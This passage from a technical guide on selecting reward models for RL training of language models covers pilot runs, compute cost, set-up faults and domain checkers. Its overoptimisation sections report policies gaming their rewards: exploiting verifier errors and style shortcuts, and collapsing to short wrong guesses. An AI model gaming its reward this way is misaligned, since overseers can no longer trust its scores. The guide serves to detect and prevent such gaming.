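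Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were then each used as the judge in PPO training of the same Qwen3-8B policy. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with one written beforehand by another model. The policy received +1 if its response won and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its response was longer than the other by more than a set limit of 40 to 60 per cent. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on the held-out benchmarks, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

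Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. A judge might prefer the better of two replies to an upset person because it has bullet points, rather than because it is kinder. A policy trained by that judge could learn to add bullet points. The researchers had Gemini-3-Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning was wrong in 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

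They then defined a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasoning are right. Across the reward models they tested, fidelity's correlation with the policy's final average was between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. When we exclude it and recalculate from the six other published results on HelpSteer3, the correlation is about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity also failed to predict one comparison. Further training of Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity on all three benchmarks, yet the resulting policy scored slightly higher, 59.4 compared with 59.1.

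Skywork-Reward, ArmoRM and InternLM2-Reward give a score without reasons, so fidelity can't be measured for them. The nearest substitute is testing them with the altered inputs described earlier.

The successful run also has a warning for teams that care about checkable tasks:

| Benchmark | Before PPO | After PPO with Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.1 |
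| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 32.0 | 29.6 |
| WildBench (general) | 72.8 | 83.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (general) | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| MultiChallenge (conversation) | 42.9 | 58.6 |

The average rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but all the gains came from the last three rows. The policy got slightly worse on every mathematics, science, code and precise-instruction benchmark. Some of these drops are small enough to be noise, and the training prompts were mostly general. But a team watching only the average would have concluded that the reward model was improving the policy in every area.

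### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls. A score that rises faster than quality is normal and not in itself a sign of overoptimisation. For example, if the score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance, then selecting responses that score 2 points higher on average raises quality by only 1 point, because half of the extra score is error. Quality falls when the policy finds responses that score high because they are bad in a particular way, such as confident short guesses.

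*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs in which an imperfect verifier accepted or rejected each response. Each run used only 320 responses, from 20 rounds with two prompts per round and eight responses per prompt. Acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The pattern was the same in all five repetitions.

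The published figures are consistent with a verifier that accepted every correct response. If so, its false-positive rate was about 56 per cent at the start and J was 0.44, which would have been enough for the policy to improve if the errors had been random. By the end, J was close to zero because the policy had learned to trigger the errors. More than half of the responses the verifier accepted at the start were wrong, which helps to explain how quickly the policy learned to do this.

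Reward models that score individual reasoning steps can fail in the same way. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes the GRPO experiment mentioned earlier, in which part of the reward gain came from style. With a 1.5B Skywork model of this type, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. With a 7B Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

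Adding a second reward can cause a similar failure even if both rewards measure what they are supposed to. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short response. Adding the two rewards gave a short guess as much credit as a correct solution, which is much harder to produce. One policy learned to answer a problem about remainders in 8 tokens, giving only a number, which was wrong. For Qwen3-4B, the chance that at least one of four responses was correct was 0.220 when the rewards were added and 0.581 when only correct responses could earn the brevity reward. Giving brevity a lower weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

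Many teams add a length or format reward to a reward model's score. The total can then rise while the important part falls, so teams should record each part separately.

### Designing a pilot run

No labelled test or best-of-N result can replace a short training run with the actual policy. This run should use the same policy, prompts, algorithm, response length and drift penalty as the full run. A smaller policy from the same family would need less compute, but Razin and colleagues' results suggest that the best reward model can differ even between related policies.

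A reasonable first run is 100 updates with 64 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt, or 51,200 responses in total. Most of the failures described above would probably appear by then. If neither the score nor accuracy has changed after 100 updates, the team should first look for a scaling problem, such as a penalty that is too large for the reward model's range of scores.

The team also needs held-out prompts in each domain. With 500 prompts per domain and four responses to each, the earlier formula gives an effective sample of about 800 responses if responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The interval around an accuracy of 50 per cent is then about ±3.5 points. The measured change in accuracy between checkpoints on the same prompts is usually less noisy. For three domains, checking before training and after every 20 updates takes 36,000 responses, not far below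 the number used for training.

At each check, the team should record:

- the average score from the reward model, and any other reward separately
- accuracy in each domain according to the checker
- the reward model's AUC within prompts on the new responses, and its false-positive rate if training uses a threshold
- average length, the share of near-identical responses, and the drift from the reference model

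Where no checker exists, people can compare a sample of the trained policy's responses with the original policy's without knowing which is which. If a language model judges instead, it should come from a different family than the reward model, or both may miss the same flaws.

The team should fix its stopping rules before the run. Five checks in each of three domains make 15 comparisons with the starting policy. If each comparison has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a false drop and the chances are independent, almost a third of runs will have at least one false alarm. A sensible rule would therefore require a drop at two consecutive checks, unless the first drop is very large.

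| Sign | Probable cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises and accuracy falls at two checks in a row | Overoptimisation | Stop and return to the last good checkpoint |
| Average accuracy rises but falls in one domain | A weakness in that domain | Remove the domain from this reward model's prompts |
| False-positive rate rises on new responses | The policy is learning to trigger errors | Stop and read the accepted wrong responses |
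| Length changes sharply or responses become nearly identical | A shortcut in style or format | Stop and test the shortcut with altered inputs |
| A secondary reward nears its maximum while accuracy falls | The policy prefers the easier reward | Give that reward only to correct responses |

For policies that reason before answering, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents another sign of exploitation, a measure called TRACE that is higher when a policy can earn its reward with less reasoning. In GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, TRACE rose sharply once the policy began to exploit a loophole, and the reward rose at the same time. In a run without exploitation, TRACE fell. A rise isn't proof of exploitation, since a policy may also learn to solve easy prompts with less reasoning, so the team should compare TRACE with accuracy.

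If a checker covers some of the prompts, the team can do a control run on those prompts with the checker's reward and the same settings. If both runs fail, the settings are probably the cause, but if only the run with the reward model fails, the reward model is the likely cause. A second short run without the drift penalty can serve as a stress test, because the policy will usually reach the reward model's weak points sooner.

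Pilot runs are more useful for rejecting bad reward models than for ranking good ones. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the nine suitable reward models ended within 1.2 points of each other, and single runs can differ by more than that by chance. If two candidates pass, the team would need to repeat each run several times to tell them apart, so it may be better to choose the one that is cheaper to run.

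A pilot can also miss rare faults. A response type that appears once in 10,000 responses will appear about five times in a pilot of this size, too rarely for the policy to learn much from it. During a full run, it may appear often enough for the policy to start producing it more often. The team should therefore keep the same checks and stopping rules throughout training, choose the final checkpoint by held-out accuracy instead of the reward model's score, and then test that checkpoint on a separate set of prompts.

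## Measuring latency, memory and hardware cost

When two reward models both pass a pilot run, the cost of running them can decide which one to use. That cost depends mostly on the kind of model. A scalar model only reads the prompt and response, while a generative model also writes a judgement, one token at a time. A checker that runs code needs CPUs instead of GPUs, plus a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no harm.

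### Estimating memory and computation

Each parameter takes two bytes in 16-bit form, so an 8B model needs 16 GB for its weights. A reward model needs no memory for gradients or optimiser state, because its weights don't change while the policy trains. Training an 8B policy in the usual mixed-precision set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB.

The reward model also needs memory for intermediate results, which grows with the number of tokens it processes at once. For a Llama-based 8B model, a batch of 64 responses with 1,000 tokens each needs roughly 5 GB. A 27B model has 54 GB of weights, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU but not on a 40 GB one.

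Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a scoring pass takes

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

This leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other. For a Llama-based 8B model, that part adds about 2 per cent at 1,000 tokens and 26 per cent at 16,000.

Suppose a training step has 512 prompts with 16 responses each, and each prompt-response pair has 1,000 tokens. The reward model then processes 8,192 pairs, or about 8.2 million tokens. An 8B model needs 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations to do this. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical peak of NVIDIA's H100, would take about 330 seconds.

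| Model size | Weights | Operations per step | Time on one GPU | Time on eight GPUs | GPU-hours for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.2 GB | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ | 25 s | 3 s | 7 |
| 1.8B | 3.6 GB | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 74 s | 9 s | 20 |
| 8B | 16 GB | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 328 s | 41 s | 91 |
| 27B | 54 GB | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1,106 s | 138 s | 307 |

Small models often use a GPU less efficiently, so the 0.6B model's real time would probably be longer than the table suggests.

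A larger model is not always worth the extra computation. Liu and colleagues report an average of 70.9 over seven benchmarks for the 0.6B Skywork-Reward-V2 model and 71.2 for the older 27B model, which needs 45 times as much computation. Within the V2 models built on Qwen3, the average rises to 75.2 at 1.7B, 77.8 at 4B and 79.3 at 8B. Each step up at least doubles the computation and brings a smaller gain than the last. The models differ more on code, as described earlier, than on these averages, so a team with code in its training mix may still need the 8B model.

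### The extra cost of writing a judgement

To write one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. With 16 GB of weights and a memory speed of 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, this takes at least 5.3 milliseconds, so a judgement of 1,000 tokens takes at least 5.3 seconds. Reading a 1,000-token prompt and response takes about 0.04 seconds at the rate assumed above.

The GPU can write many judgements at once, reading the weights only once for each round of tokens. But each judgement needs its own cache of earlier tokens, which takes about 0.13 MB per token in a Llama-based 8B model. At 128 judgements at a time, writing 1,000 tokens for each of the 8,192 responses would take at least 880 seconds on one GPU. Adding the 330 seconds for reading brings the step to at least 1,210 seconds, almost four times as long as with a scalar model of the same size.

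*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* puts the compute an 8B scalar model uses per sample at that of decoding one token, compared with thousands of tokens or more for o3-mini. This comparison omits the compute both kinds of model need to process the input, but it is roughly right about the difference in generating output.

Judges that compare pairs can require far more computation. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgements per prompt, or 61,440 for the whole step. Comparing each response with one fixed reference takes only 16 per prompt. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from rankings by generative models. With 8B models that reason before judging, it reports a training time of 10.6 hours, nearly the same as for its baseline. Running the judges in parallel kept the time down. Repeating each judgement eight times and taking a vote added only a moderate amount of time.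 The comparison excludes scalar models, so it doesn't show how much time a team would save by using one.

### Measured speeds

Few published measurements cover the reward models discussed here, but two papers from 2026 report timings for similar or smaller ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September) gives figures for FsfairX, a 7.5-billion-parameter scalar model based on Llama 3, on 256 examples from RewardBench 2. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, July) gives figures for a much smaller model, based on DeBERTa, on a laptop with 32-bit arithmetic. All the figures in the table are for one response at a time. The latencies are means for FsfairX and medians for DeBERTa.

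| Reward model | Hardware | Software | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX 7.5B | NVIDIA A800, 80 GB | PyTorch | 39 ms |
| DeBERTa | NVIDIA RTX 3060 Laptop, 6 GB | PyTorch, default mode | 57 ms |
| DeBERTa | NVIDIA RTX 3060 Laptop, 6 GB | ONNX Runtime | 27 ms |
| DeBERTa | NVIDIA RTX 3060 Laptop, 6 GB | PyTorch, compiled | 19 ms |
| DeBERTa | AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor | PyTorch, default mode | 602 ms |
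| DeBERTa | AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor | ONNX Runtime | 336 ms |

FsfairX scored 25.7 responses a second, so the 8,192 responses in the worked step would take about 320 seconds. This is close to the estimate of 330 seconds, but partly by luck, because the test examples must have averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens. Even at its theoretical peak, the A800 could process only about 800 tokens in the 39 ms that each response took. Peak memory was 14.1 GB, barely more than the weights alone, because the test used a batch size of one.

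The software made a threefold difference on the laptop's GPU. The difference was even larger for the slowest responses. The 95th-percentile latency was 26 ms with compiled PyTorch and 148 ms in the default mode. A drawback of compiling is that PyTorch may need to recompile when it receives a new input length.

Batching can also slow scoring if responses aren't sorted by length first. Using ONNX Runtime on the GPU, Pulipaka and colleagues scored 39.8 responses per second when they processed them one at a time. In batches of eight, the rate fell to 10.0 when they padded the responses without sorting them, and rose to 53.7 when they grouped responses of similar length. The paper describes the padding inconsistently, as extending responses either to a fixed length or to the length of the longest one in the batch. Fixed-length padding is the more likely cause of the slowdown, because the rate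 had already dropped to 11.1 in batches of two, where padding to the longer response can at most double the number of tokens. Sorting by length is an easy improvement in either case.

These results come from one laptop and very small models, so the ratios may be different on a data-centre GPU. Serving software such as vLLM and SGLang can also run reward models. SGLang's *Reward models* lists the 8B and 27B Skywork v0.2 models and InternLM2-Reward 7B as supported. ArmoRM isn't on the list, so a team may have to run it with the code from its model card. An older version of vLLM's *pooling models* page warns that most of vLLM's features speed up only text generation, so a scalar model may benefit less from them than a generative one.

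### The share of a training step

Scoring is usually a small part of a training step because the policy has to write every response. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement in which generation took over 85 per cent of the step and the policy update about 10 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a breakdown for a 70B model on 64 GPUs, with 128 responses of 512 tokens:

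| Phase | Time |
|---|---|
| Generating responses | 30–45 s |
| Scoring with the reward model | 5–8 s |
| Computing the reference model's probabilities | 4–6 s |
| Updating the policy | 8–12 s |
| Copying the new weights | 0–3 s |
| Total | 50–75 s |

Scoring accounts for about a tenth of the total, so a reward model that ran twice as fast would shorten the step by only 5 per cent. These planning figures don't assume that scoring uses all the hardware efficiently. If the reward model also has 70B parameters, the earlier formula gives 0.4 seconds on 64 GPUs and about 6 seconds on four.

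When training uses pairs of responses, scoring can take an even smaller share of the total time. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) reports that, on the HH dataset, scoring took 27 minutes and DPO training took almost 7 hours.

Scoring can still take a lot of compute over a long run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* counts about 410 million scoring passes in a GRPO run with 512 prompts per batch, 8 responses per prompt and 100,000 batches. At 1,000 tokens per pass, a 7B model would need about 166 GPU-days and a 350M model about 8.

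### When latency matters

In ordinary PPO or GRPO, the update can't start until every response has a score, so the relevant figure is the time to score the whole batch. Whether one response takes 40 or 80 ms makes no difference if throughput, in responses per second, is the same. For DPO data scored in advance, only throughput matters.

Latency matters more if someone is waiting for the result, as when a chat service uses best-of-N. It also matters when the policy needs a score before it can continue, for example in a search that scores each reasoning step.

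The hardware arrangement determines how much of the scoring can run during generation. *Reward Loop* (Ding) describes two options in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library. By default, the reward model shares the policy's GPUs and starts once all the responses are complete. In the worked example on eight GPUs, an 8B reward model would add 41 seconds to the step. Alternatively, the reward model gets its own GPUs and scores each response as soon as the policy finishes it. If generation takes 300 seconds, two extra GPUs could do nearly all of the 164 seconds of scoring during that time, but they would be idle for much of each step.

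*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured how much time is saved by running an added scoring scheme alongside generation. A training step for a 7B model took 156 seconds without the scheme, 289 seconds when the scoring ran separately and 196 seconds when it ran alongside generation. For a 32B model, the times were 655, 874 and 766 seconds. The overlap removed 70 per cent of the added time for the 7B model and about half for the 32B model.

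### Running code in a sandbox

The time needed to run code depends mainly on the tests and the time limit. Suppose the worked step consists of 8,192 programs. Nine-tenths finish their tests in one second, and the rest run until a 10-second limit stops them. The average is 1.9 seconds, so 256 processor cores would need about a minute to run them all. The programs that time out account for more than half of that minute. Lowering the limit saves time but rejects correct programs that run slowly.

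Sandbox work leaves the GPUs free, so it can overlap with generation. Ding recommends asynchronous reward functions, which start many requests without waiting for each to finish. Ding also recommends running CPU-heavy work, such as checking mathematical answers, in a separate process.

A team can also combine checks that need little compute with checks that need more. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) consider large language models too slow and compute-intensive to check every answer during training. They instead add a small language model to a rule-based checker to recover correct answers that the rules reject. If the small model reads only the rejected answers, it uses less compute as the policy improves, because the rules reject fewer answers.

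### A timing protocol

The team should time each candidate on the hardware and software it will use in training:

1. Take several hundred of the policy's own responses, with the same mix of lengths as in training, and record the number of tokens in each.
2. Write down the GPU, the software versions, the numerical precision and the attention setting.
3. Run the model on the full range of lengths before starting the clock, so that loading and compiling don't count.
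4. Test batch sizes of 1, 8, 32 and 128, with and without sorting by length, and wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock.
5. Record the median and 95th-percentile latency, responses and tokens per second, and peak memory.
6. Restart the program at least five times and report the average and its interval.
7. Measure the share of a real training step that scoring takes.

Restarting matters because a single run can be misleading. Pulipaka and colleagues first measured a median latency of 1,351 ms for a second small model on the processor, more than twice DeBERTa's 602 ms. When they repeated the test on the same machine, the second model was faster, taking 468 ms to DeBERTa's 726 ms.

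For a generative reward model, the team should also record the number of tokens in each judgement and the share of judgements that reach the length limit. For a sandbox, it should record the share of programs that time out.

### Wrong templates and tokenisers

Faulty set-ups can make a good reward model look bad. The most common faults involve the chat template, the markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. A reward model is trained on text in one template, and using a different one may shift its scores unpredictably.

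According to vLLM's *Classification Usages*, the server by default adds special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, to plain-text input but not to chat messages. If a team applies the chat template itself and sends the result as plain text, the model may receive two start tokens.

When the policy and the reward model come from different families, the same token ID stands for different text in each, so the training software has to turn the policy's tokens back into text, apply the reward model's template and tokenise again. verl's *Config Explanation* describes settings for this, which the user has to turn on.

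A team can also mistake another number in the output for the reward score. vLLM's *Reward Usages* treats the Skywork models as giving one score per response and InternLM2-Reward as giving one value per token. LightLLM's guide to deploying reward models, *奖励模型部署配置*, ends its example input for InternLM2 with a special reward marker. The mistake happens when a team omits the marker or reads the value at another position.

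### Truncated text and altered scores

The server may truncate inputs that are too long, and vLLM can keep either the first or the last tokens. Keeping the first removes the end of the response, often including the final answer, while keeping the last removes part of the question. Either can make the reward model look biased against long responses. The team should count the truncated inputs and compute accuracy without them. It should also count the responses that the policy left unfinished because it reached its length limit.

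In Ding's sample code, a generative judge can write up to 4,096 tokens, and the program assigns a score of 0 if it can't find a number at the end. A correct response can therefore get 0 if the judge reaches the limit before giving its score.

A less obvious fault is applying a function that squeezes scores between 0 and 1. vLLM usually applies one unless the user turns it off, as Ding's code for scalar models does. Suppose the function is logistic and four responses have raw scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0. Their GRPO advantages change from 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 to 0.93, 0.38, 0.38 and −1.69. The order doesn't change, so the AUC within prompts stays the same and can't be used to detect the fault.

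### Lower numerical precision

Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they need and can speed up scoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that production systems use 8-bit reward models during training. A team can use its own labelled responses to check whether 8-bit storage harms a particular model.

Even 16-bit scores are coarse. The common format bfloat16 keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so between 8 and 16 it can represent only multiples of 1/16. The scores of 13.69 and −9.19 on Skywork's model card fit this pattern, since they match 13.6875 and −9.1875 rounded to two decimals. A difference of 0.03 between two good responses can thus disappear or double, and GRPO would amplify the error when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Computing the last layer in 32 bits reduces the problem with almost no extra time or memory.

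High agreement over a whole dataset can hide this noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a correlation of 0.9996 after rescoring, which leaves an error of about 2.8 per cent of the overall spread. If the scores in one group are spread a tenth as widely, the same error is 28 per cent of that group's spread.

In the Hugging Face thread *Reward model returns 0 scores for all cases*, the user iseesaw reported that Skywork's 27B reward model scored every response 0 on four GPUs. Skywork couldn't reproduce the problem on two, four or eight GPUs, but another user had it on eight. The last reply recommends using bfloat16 and replacing the default attention implementation with FlashAttention 2.

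To catch these faults, the team can score about 100 responses of varied length twice, once with the model card's code and once with the training software, and compare each pair of scores. Pulipaka and colleagues used this method to find a missing input that had shifted one model's scores by up to 0.1. The team should compare the largest difference with the model's usual score gap between correct and incorrect responses. A shift of 0.1 hardly matters for Skywork's 8B model, but it could reverse many of ArmoRM's rankings because its score gaps are so small. The check takes minutes and is worth repeating after every change of software, GPU or precision.

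## Choosing a reward signal for each domain

A reward model is worth using in a domain only if it scores responses better than the available alternative, usually a checker. Checkers fail in different ways in mathematics, code and instruction following, so a reward model with the same error rates in all three can still be useful in only some of them.

### Mathematics: checkers that reject correct answers

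Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but they often reject a correct one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general-science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, counted the errors of two verifiers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500:

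| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Language-model verifier | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so the false-negative and false-positive rates are higher. If half the answers were correct, the language-model verifier would have a false-negative rate of 32 per cent and a false-positive rate of 67 per cent, and J would be about zero. No other split of the 500 answers gives a J above 0.04, so the verifier's verdicts were almost unrelated to correctness. The language-model verifier accepted one response that miscopied the problem and ended in an empty answer box. In a typical mistake, the rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was the equivalent fraction 448/15625.

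Xu and colleagues examined about 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5 per cent of them, or about 87,000, were correct, and a hand check of 200 of these found one mistake. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejected, is lower. The researchers had sampled about a million responses, four for each of about 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 wrongly rejected responses were roughly a tenth of the correct ones. This agrees with the recall figures above.

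The most common causes of the checker's errors were words in the answer, formatting and notation. Better settings fix some of these errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of one configuration's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. A team should try other settings before it adds a model to correct the checker.

All these checkers need a reference answer. Proofs and newly written problems often have none, so the alternatives to a reward model are weaker there. One alternative is to treat the policy's most common answer as the reference. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37 per cent of these majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92 per cent of the rewards were right, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority answer and so were still marked wrong.

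### Code: tests that accept faulty programs

Tests tend to make the opposite mistake and pass wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies using MBPP's original tests as the reward, about three per problem, and compared the results with those of a newer set averaging 105 per problem. In the main experiment, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the newer ones. An audit confirmed that 48 per cent of these were wrong, with a 95 per cent interval of 36 to 61. It did not confirm a fault in the others, so the newer set is not a perfect standard either.

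Tests for larger software projects have gaps too. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, in which an attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass. The attacker succeeded on 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks with one attempt per task, and on 28.5 per cent with repeated attempts. These are the shares of tasks with a gap, not false-positive rates, and a policy that isn't searching for gaps would run into fewer of them. Having a language model write extra tests can make the test suite worse, since 61.9 per cent of such tests in the same audit were defective and rejected the reference patch.

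Zhang also describes a way to find weak tests before training that takes little compute. The team samples 16 programs per problem from the untrained policy and counts those that pass the original tests but fail a stricter set. Ranking the problems by this count gave a correlation of 0.80 with the false reward each problem later produced. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the false reward.

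Even weak tests are hard for a scalar reward model to beat. Training on MBPP's original tests lowered the score of Zhang's policy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points, while most of the 2024 reward models ranked programs little better than chance. A reward model for code is therefore mainly worth considering for problems without tests, or as a second check on programs that pass their tests.

### Instruction following: constraints without quality

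A program can count words, search for a forbidden letter or confirm that a response is valid JSON, but it can't assess quality, so 200 words of nonsense will pass a 200-word limit. The program and the reward model therefore cover different parts of the task. The main alternative to the reward model is a language-model judge that works through a list of criteria.

Such judges vary widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report results for 18 of them on the harder half of the disputed items in RubricEval, a benchmark for judging instruction following. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of incorrect items rejected, ranged from 55.7 to 84.8 per cent. J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, ranged from 0.11 to 0.70. In another study they cite, a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better policies when used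 for training, so a team should include a checklist judge among its candidates.

### Using the checker or the model alone

The simplest reward is 1 if the checker accepts a response and 0 if it doesn't. The team can instead use a model's verdict or score. Cai and colleagues compared the two on mathematics, along with a combination in which a small language model re-examined a random tenth of the answers the checker rejected. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks, in per cent.

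| Policy | Before training | Checker alone | Language model alone | Checker plus re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 |

All four policies did better when trained with the checker alone than with the language model alone, and training with the language model left Llama worse than before. The language model was a generative verifier, so a good scalar reward model might do better. But Gupta and Joshi also cite a case in which a reward model for reasoning steps, used as the only reward, lowered a policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1 to 31.2 per cent.

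### Ranking the responses that pass

When correctness is necessary but not sufficient, as in instruction following, the team can put the checker first:

1. Run the checker on every response in the group and give each failure a reward of 0.
2. Score the responses that pass with the reward model, and rescale those scores to between 0 and 0.1.
3. Give each passing response a reward of 1 plus its rescaled score.

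A failing response then can't get a higher reward than a passing one, however highly the reward model scores its style. Suppose two of four responses pass, with rewards of 1.1 and 1, and the two that fail get 0. The GRPO advantages are 1.09 and 0.90 for the passing responses and −1.00 for each failing one, so the checker determines most of the update.

When all four responses pass, however, the reward model determines the whole update, because GRPO magnifies even tiny score differences. Reducing the reward model's share below 0.1 has no effect. A team that wants it to have little influence has to leave out the division by the standard deviation or skip the groups in which every response passes.

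The best evidence for this order comes from the brevity experiment described earlier, in which the policy did far better when only correct responses could earn the second reward. That reward was for length, so the result supports the order of the steps but not any particular reward model. Gupta and Joshi describe a related method that uses a step-scoring reward model only when every response in the group fails. This method avoided the exploitation that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward.

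For code, the team can require a program to pass both the tests and a model's review. If the tests and the model each accept 10 per cent of faulty programs and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent get through. But a subtle bug may escape both, and if the model accepts half of the faulty programs that pass the tests, 5 per cent get through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that the errors of such chained checks must be measured on the generator's own mistakes, because a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. The team should therefore test the model on faulty programs that come from the team's own policy and have passed the tests.

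A reviewer that has to produce a failing input is safer than one that only gives a verdict, because the team can run the program on that input. Deng and colleagues tested their reviewer, Arbiter, on 1,046 programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before a user exposed a fault. Arbiter found a valid failing input for 51 per cent. Confirming such an input requires a reference solution and a program that checks whether the input is legal.

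### Re-examining the responses that fail

A model can also re-examine only the checker's rejections, as Xu and colleagues' small model does. If the checker has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, and the model accepts a share $r$ of the correct rejected responses and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, then J changes by

$$(1-R)\,r - (1-F)\,f$$

With a typical mathematics checker ($R = 0.9$, $F = 0$) and $r = 0.9$, re-examination raises J only if $f$ is below 0.09. The limit is this low because the checker makes few mistakes for the model to correct. With a recall of 0.5, as on some science questions, the limit rises to 0.45.

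Whether adding a reward model helps also depends on the share of responses that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the checker accepts 90 of them and nothing else. Used on the rejected responses, a model with $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ adds 9 correct responses and 45 wrong ones. J rises from 0.90 to 0.94, but precision falls from 1 to 0.69. The share of the signal left under ordinary GRPO, $\alpha$ from the earlier section, falls from 0.94 to 0.80. If half the responses were correct, the same model would raise $\alpha$ from 0.90 to 0.94.

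The training results are mixed. Cai and colleagues found that re-examination beat the checker alone for only one policy in four, as the table above shows. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 2.8 points for a second Qwen policy, in addition to the gain described earlier, with 6 per cent more training time. Differences in set-up probably explain the mixed results. Xu and colleagues re-examined every rejection and trained on problems chosen because the checker had made mistakes on them. Cai and colleagues re-examined a tenth of the rejections and used DeepScaleR, a dataset that, according to Xu and colleagues, consists mostly of easily checked answers. For the weaker of Xu and colleagues' policies, almost all of the gain came from a benchmark of hard-to-check answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6 to 68.7 per cent. Accuracy on the other three benchmarks changed by little more than a point in either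 direction.

### An order of acceptance tests

A team with several candidates can save most of its effort by starting with the tests that take the least work, since a candidate that fails one doesn't need the rest. The order below assumes the team has already listed which prompts have a usable checker.

| Step | Test | Approximate cost | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the licence, base model and training data | An hour | A model that the team may not use, or whose data contain the test items |
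| 2 | Score 100 responses with the model card's code and with the training software | Minutes | A faulty set-up |
| 3 | Score empty responses, single symbols and stock openings | Minutes | A model that rewards junk |
| 4 | Score labelled responses from the policy in each domain | A few GPU-hours, plus labels | A model no better than chance, length or the existing checker |
| 5 | Simulate best-of-N on the same responses | Almost nothing | A model whose top-ranked responses are often wrong |
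| 6 | Score altered versions of the responses | Rewriting and hand checks | Strong reliance on style or wording |
| 7 | Time a full training batch | An hour | A model that is too slow |
| 8 | Train a pilot | GPU-days | Errors that the policy quickly learns to trigger, or a poor match with the policy |

The third test is easy to overlook. Gupta and Joshi report that junk responses (single symbols and generic openings) produced average false-positive rates of 80.6 per cent in Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent in GPT-4o when used as judges. For a scalar reward model, the team should compare each junk response's score with those of correct responses to the same prompt.

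A model that passes the first seven steps can still fail the pilot. Gupta and Joshi mention a step-scoring reward model that withstood attacks computed from its own gradients, but a policy learned to exploit it in training.

### Setting a cut-off

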